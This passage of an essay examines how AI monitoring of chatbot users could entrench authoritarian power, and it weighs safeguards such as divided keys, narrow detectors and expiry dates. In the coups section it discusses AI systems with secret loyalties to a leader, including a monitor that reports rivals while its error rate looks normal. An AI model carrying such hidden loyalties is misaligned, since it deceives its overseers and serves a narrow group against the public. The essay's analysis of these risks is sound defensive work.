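That is more than 11 times the Stasi's full-time staff. At $100 a day each, they would cost about $104 million a day. A small language model could read the same messages for $50,000 a day, assuming 500 tokens per message and 10 cents per million tokens. These prices are invented, but even at five times the price, the model would cost about 1/400 as much as the human readers. If it flagged 0.05 per cent of messages, about 520 people could read all the flagged messages in a day. If a second model reviewed them instead, the operator might need only the engineers who maintain the system.

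This could lead to entrenchment in four steps:

1. Software replaces readers and informants, so the operator can watch everyone without persuading many people to help.
2. The operator depends on fewer people, so a refusal by an ordinary employee matters less.
3. The monitor finds opponents earlier, before they have enough supporters to be hard to stop.
4. Fewer people are left who could remove the operator or restrict the monitor, so the operator can extend it further.

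The third step is where monitoring of AI users could help a government most. Someone planning a protest might ask a chatbot to translate a leaflet, or to explain the law on public assemblies, weeks before the event. The Stasi would have needed an informant in the group to learn this. Suppose each member of a movement recruits R others on average, and the government stops a share d of members before they recruit anyone. The movement grows only if:

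R(1 − d) > 1

If R is 1.5, the movement shrinks once the government stops more than a third of its members in time. Such a government would care little about false positives. If it arrests three innocent people for every organiser, it still stops the organiser, and the other arrests may frighten people out of joining. A monitor can therefore keep a government in power even if it is far too inaccurate to use fairly.

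However, automating surveillance removes only part of a ruler's dependence on other people. Software can read messages but cannot arrest anyone, and police, judges and prison guards can still refuse to act on what it finds.

### Authoritarian drift, coups and lock-in

In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025), Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues that machines could also replace some of the police. Tokson describes Chinese police robots that follow a wanted person until officers arrive, and others that knock suspects over or fire nets at them. A commander with enough of these machines would need fewer willing officers and, in the extreme case, could dominate an area without any human allies.

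His main example of what would be lost is from South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and politicians barricaded the doors, and the soldiers did not fire on them. One soldier pointed his rifle at an opposition spokeswoman after she grabbed it, but he backed down when she asked if he was ashamed. Parliament voted to end martial law within hours. Tokson argues that an automated force would have followed its orders.

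Human reluctance is an unreliable protection, though. In June 1989, four months before the police held back in Leipzig, Chinese troops fired on crowds in Beijing. Some AI models might also refuse. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic notes that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate. Those others could refuse, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to provide a similar check. But whoever controls a model's training can remove that refusal, and a classifier that only produces a score cannot refuse.

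Tokson also expects surveillance to give officials more discretion. A system that watches everyone would probably catch nearly everyone committing some minor offence, such as jaywalking, so the police would have legal grounds to arrest almost anybody they chose. An AI provider could abuse its usage policy in the same way if most heavy users had broken some rule at least once.

He cites early evidence that fewer people protest after public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance. With fewer demonstrations to suppress, an autocracy could look less violent, and outsiders who judged it by arrests might think it had become more tolerant. Most of the severe cases he describes come from China, where the ruling party already had firm control, so they are better evidence that surveillance protects autocracies than that it creates them.

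Barez, Friend and colleagues also examine democracies in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*. They claim only that machine learning can strengthen executives and weaken basic rights, not that it is a main cause of the worldwide shift towards authoritarian government. One of their cases is SyRI, a Dutch system that scored people for their risk of welfare fraud. In 2020 a Dutch court ordered the government to stop using it, which shows that a democracy can reverse course.

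Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They identify three things that would make it easier for a small group to seize power:

- AI systems could replace soldiers and officials while being loyal only to a leader.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most useful capabilities, such as military planning or cyberattacks.

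Monitoring could contribute to all three. For example, a monitor secretly loyal to the leader could report his rivals and ignore his allies, and its overall error rate might still look normal. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules that forbid AI systems to help with coups, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing capabilities among several institutions. The full scenario would require AI to do most of the work that soldiers and officials now do, which is much more than reading messages.

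A regime that seizes power may also fail to keep it. According to *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, even the most successful totalitarian regimes rarely last more than a few decades, because of internal resistance, war or succession problems. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar point on the blog Econlib (2005), noting that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao.

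Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that a regime has to stop reformers from rising to the top if it is to last, and that better surveillance could help it identify doubters within the ruling party. Medicine that kept a dictator alive for much longer would postpone the succession. A world government would remove rival countries, which can defeat a regime in war or show its citizens that people live better elsewhere.

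Some arithmetic shows how much would have to change. If a regime has a constant chance h of falling each year, its chance of surviving T years is:

(1 − h)ᵀ

If the yearly risk h is 3 per cent, a regime lasts 33 years on average, and its chance of surviving for 1,000 years is less than one in ten trillion. If h is 0.3 per cent, it lasts 333 years on average and has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching 1,000. Surveillance would therefore have to help remove about nine-tenths of the yearly risk before a thousand-year regime became a serious possibility. It could greatly reduce the risk from resistance, but would do much less to reduce the risk from a foreign army or a leader's old age.

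Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could remove most of the remaining risk. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. An AGI that ran a government would not die, and it could protect its goals from gradual change by storing copies and comparing them. If each of three copies of a piece of data independently becomes corrupt with probability p, a majority vote gives the wrong answer with probability:

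3p² − 2p³

This reduces an error rate of 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent, and more copies would reduce it further. To interpret the stored goals in new situations, the institution could restart an uncorrupted copy of the original AI and consult it. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it could defeat outside threats.

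To make its control permanent, an institution would have to detect opposition reliably, and a system that already reads everyone's conversations would give it the means. A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents is a very long way from this kind of lock-in. Lock-in need not be bad, since the same methods could protect a constitution with free elections, but people who later discovered a flaw in that constitution might be unable to correct it.

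### Bostrom on totalitarian risk

Nick Bostrom accepts much of the case against his panopticon. He writes that stronger social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use surveillance to take away the anonymity that protects unpopular people. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might never let anyone try an alternative. He also quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials switched on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and very useful to anyone who later wanted to abuse them.

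Bostrom responds partly by arguing that surveillance could make power more transparent. In his design, software and other people watch the officers. Surveillance might also let countries check whether others were keeping to an arms treaty, and a well-designed system could show each official only the information needed for a particular decision.

He suggests that the public could do some of the reviewing. The system would send an anonymised recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would receive the identifiable version only if at least 10 per cent of them voted for an investigation. This would bring back many people who could refuse to cooperate. But the threshold is too low to protect an unpopular minority. If 15 per cent of the population would vote to investigate any critic of the government, a random panel would have about a 94 per cent chance of including at least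 ten of them. Requiring 50 votes would make it almost impossible for that group to trigger an investigation alone, but it would also let through some real plotters whose preparations looked harmless to most people.

Transparency of this kind restrains powerful people only if others can see what they do. A system that let officials watch everyone without being watched themselves would have the opposite effect. AI companies could best apply the idea by monitoring their own insiders. An engineer with access to an unrestricted model, or an executive who can change a classifier's rules, could do far more to concentrate power than an ordinary customer could, so someone outside the company should receive a record of what these insiders do.

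Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in a calm period might pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic. The USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, gives this some support, since President Bush signed it only 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But a panicking government could take over the careful project and remove its safeguards, which would be faster than building a new system. Bostrom notes that even a system that stayed uncorrupted could inspire copies elsewhere without the same democratic protections.

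### Weighing catastrophe against permanent tyranny

Bostrom says that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for protection against catastrophe. We can write down what that depends on. Let c be the chance of a catastrophe without the surveillance system, and e the share of that chance that the system would remove beyond what narrower measures already achieve. Let t be the added chance of a permanent tyranny, and k how bad that tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. On these terms alone, the system does more good than harm if:

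ce > tk

| Chance of catastrophe (c) | Extra share prevented (e) | Largest acceptable t if tyranny is equally bad | Largest acceptable t if tyranny is ten times as bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 8% | 0.8% |

Nobody has a good estimate of t. In his 2008 chapter, Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The two estimates may cover different periods and kinds of regime, and neither measures how much a surveillance system would add to the risk. If universal surveillance raised Caplan's figure by a tenth, to 5.5 per cent, t would be 0.5 percentage points. That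 would be acceptable in the second row of the table if tyranny were as bad as the catastrophe, but not if it were ten times as bad. It would be unacceptable in the first row in either case.

The value of k depends on which catastrophe is meant. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes the death of 15 per cent of humanity, after which the survivors might rebuild within a few generations. A permanent tyranny could easily be worse than that. But extinction is also permanent, and many people would think it worse than tyranny, because people under a tyranny can still have lives worth living. So two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about the system.

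Caplan thinks trying to prevent doom is the greater danger. He worries that exaggerated fears could be used to justify a world government, which could then turn totalitarian, and he says the history of totalitarianism shows that moderation and inaction are underrated. His examples are mostly economic. Governments that did little about poverty often saw it decline gradually, while some that waged total war on it caused famines. But those governments had time to watch and correct their policies, while the danger Bostrom describes might leave only days.

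The risks can also increase each other. If surveillance radicalises people, as Ćirković fears, the operator could cite the new attackers as a reason to expand the system that helped create them, and a failing system would look more necessary each year. Ćirković would break this cycle with deradicalisation, and guesses that people radicalised by totalitarianism may be easier to bring back than other would-be destroyers, because their opposition to it suggests some remaining moral sense. This is only a hypothesis, but if deradicalisation worked, it would reduce both c and t.

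Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the estimates will usually come from the people who want to run a surveillance system. The calculation therefore shouldn't be the basis for a system that nobody could later dismantle. It is a safer basis for a system designed to keep t small. Monitoring by one of several AI companies probably meets that condition, as long as the monitoring stays with that company.

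### How a company's monitoring could become a state's

A company that monitors its own service can refuse to answer a question or close an account. The user can then go to a competitor, run an open-weight model or do without AI. A state that monitors everyone can imprison people, and the only way to escape it is to leave the country. Three developments could make a company's monitoring more like a state's.

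The first is market concentration. If one company served nearly everybody, a ban could shut someone out of a tool they needed for work or study. Concentration can also be hard to see. If five chatbot companies buy their classifier from the same supplier, the same system monitors the users of all five, and a government could change its rules by persuading or ordering just that supplier.

The second is legal compulsion, which may be secret. Under its PRISM programme, the National Security Agency obtained users' communications from large American internet companies. Barez and colleagues say the companies secretly let the agency into their servers, although the companies denied giving it direct access. British ministers can issue confidential "technical capability notices" that require a company to change its systems. In February 2025, after the Washington Post reported that Apple had received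 such a notice, the company withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users.

Governments can sometimes obtain people's data without a legal order. Barez and colleagues report that Amazon's Ring had more than 1,300 partnerships with American police forces before 2024, when it paused the portal that officers used to ask customers for recordings. Ring introduced a similar feature the following year through Axon, a police technology company. A company can therefore drop a voluntary restriction when it sees a commercial reason to cooperate. Canada's bill on AI companies is more open than these arrangements, since Parliament is debating it in public.

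The third is a shared database of banned users. Lantern, a programme launched in 2023 by the Tech Coalition, an industry group, already lets member technology companies share details such as usernames and email addresses linked to child sexual abuse. Each company should treat these as clues and investigate for itself.

A shared ban list can do much more harm if companies accept one another's decisions without checking them. Suppose three AI providers each wrongly ban one user in a thousand, and their errors are independent. A person who uses all three has a one in a billion chance of losing access to all of them by mistake. If every provider enforces the others' bans, the chance rises to about three in a thousand, which would be about 30,000 people out of ten million such users. Without sharing, the true chance would be higher than one in a billion, because a biologist's questions might set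 off all three monitors, but it would still be far lower than with sharing.

Employers have run such lists without computers and without orders from any state. In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator raided the Consulting Association, which held files on 3,213 construction workers, many of them active in trade unions. More than 40 companies had used it to check job applicants. Workers did not know the files existed, so they could not correct false entries, and some went years without regular work.

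### Safeguards and who could undo them

A safeguard against permanent central control has to withstand attempts to remove it. Every such safeguard also lets some dangerous users through or slows the response to them.

| Safeguard | Who could undo it | What protection it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several independent operators | Companies that merge or share a monitor, or a government that makes them use one | A banned attacker can try the next company |
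| Divided keys | Whoever appoints enough of the keyholders, or can make the software copy text before encrypting it | Delay, and the refusal of some justified requests |
| Narrow detectors fixed in public | The operator, or a legislature that permits secret changes | Slower responses to new attacks, and more information for attackers |
| Expiry dates | The legislature or company that set them | Monitoring may lapse during a real threat |
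| An outside power to switch the system off | A government that captures or ignores the body holding this power | Nobody watches for misuse until the system restarts |

If a single company has a 90 per cent chance of catching a plotter, the plotter has a 10 per cent chance of getting past it. If five companies each have an independent 90 per cent chance, and do no more than ban the account, a plotter who tries all five has a 41 per cent chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). Companies could recover some of the lost protection by sharing a list of only confirmed cases of catastrophic misuse. They should tell each person listed, let one successful appeal clear the entry everywhere, and delete it after a fixed period. Any exceptions to telling the person would have to be short, or the list would become another secret blacklist.

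**Divided keys.** A method called secret sharing can split an encryption key among five people so that any three can use it. The software hides the key s in a random curve:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x²

It does the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, and each person receives one point on the curve. Three points are enough to work out the curve and therefore the key, but two leave every possible key equally likely.

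If each of five keyholders would approve a justified request 90 per cent of the time and an abusive one 10 per cent of the time, requiring at least three approvals would let through 99 per cent of justified requests and about 0.9 per cent of abusive ones. Requiring all five would stop nearly every abusive request but also block 41 per cent of justified ones. These figures assume that the keyholders decide independently. If a president appoints three of them, the president in effect controls approval. A different body could appoint each keyholder, and the group could include a judge, a privacy regulator and someone chosen by opposition parties.

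Having customers store the data also divides control. But flags can still reveal private information if the operator alone sets the rules for flagging, so changes to the classifier should require several signatures as well.

**Narrow detectors.** A classifier trained only on requests for help with pathogens would be of little use for finding dissidents. A language model that applies a written policy is more dangerous in this respect, because an operator could redirect it to a new target by editing a sentence. An operator monitoring for catastrophic misuse could use the narrower classifier and accept the extra work of retraining it. The operator could publish the categories and a fingerprint of the approved version, but show the full classifier only to auditors so that attackers could not test their requests against a private copy.

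Barez and colleagues want a log that includes a zero-knowledge proof for each decision. The proof would let outsiders confirm, without seeing the conversation, that the approved model had produced the result. They list this as an open research problem because existing tools are brittle. Such proofs also would not help if legislators had approved a bad rule.

Tokson would put the limit in law. Police could search camera footage after someone reported a crime, perhaps only a serious one, but AI systems could not report crimes themselves. Applied to chatbots, this rule would stop a state from monitoring everybody, but also from discovering a plotter whom nobody had reported. A legislature could exempt a short list of catastrophic harms, but then it would have to resist adding to the list after each new crime.

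**Expiry dates** on surveillance powers often disappoint, as the USA PATRIOT Act shows. Congress set 16 of the Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Section 215, which the government had used to collect telephone records, did lapse in March 2020. An expiry date works better if the stored data and the trained classifier are deleted when the legal power expires, since otherwise the operator can keep them ready for the next emergency. Each renewal should also require new evidence that the monitoring works and a larger majority than the last. However, Congress could change these renewal rules by an ordinary vote unless they were part of the Constitution.

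In 2019, after repeated technical problems, the NSA stopped using the smaller telephone records programme that had replaced its original one. The New York Times reported in 2020 that the smaller programme had cost $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation. Agencies do sometimes give up a system that does little for them. They would be much less willing to give up one that protected them from their opponents, so they should not be the only ones who decide whether to switch a system off.

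Courts and legislatures can order the monitoring shut down, but they need someone who can do it and confirm that no copies are still running. An operator can make that harder by using the same system to detect fraud, filter spam and handle billing, so that switching off the surveillance would also break the service. Monitoring for catastrophic misuse should therefore run separately, and an outside body could test this once a year by turning it off for an hour without letting the operator choose when. During the test, the models could refuse advanced requests about biology and cyberattacks, which would inconvenience some researchers but give plotters little to gain.
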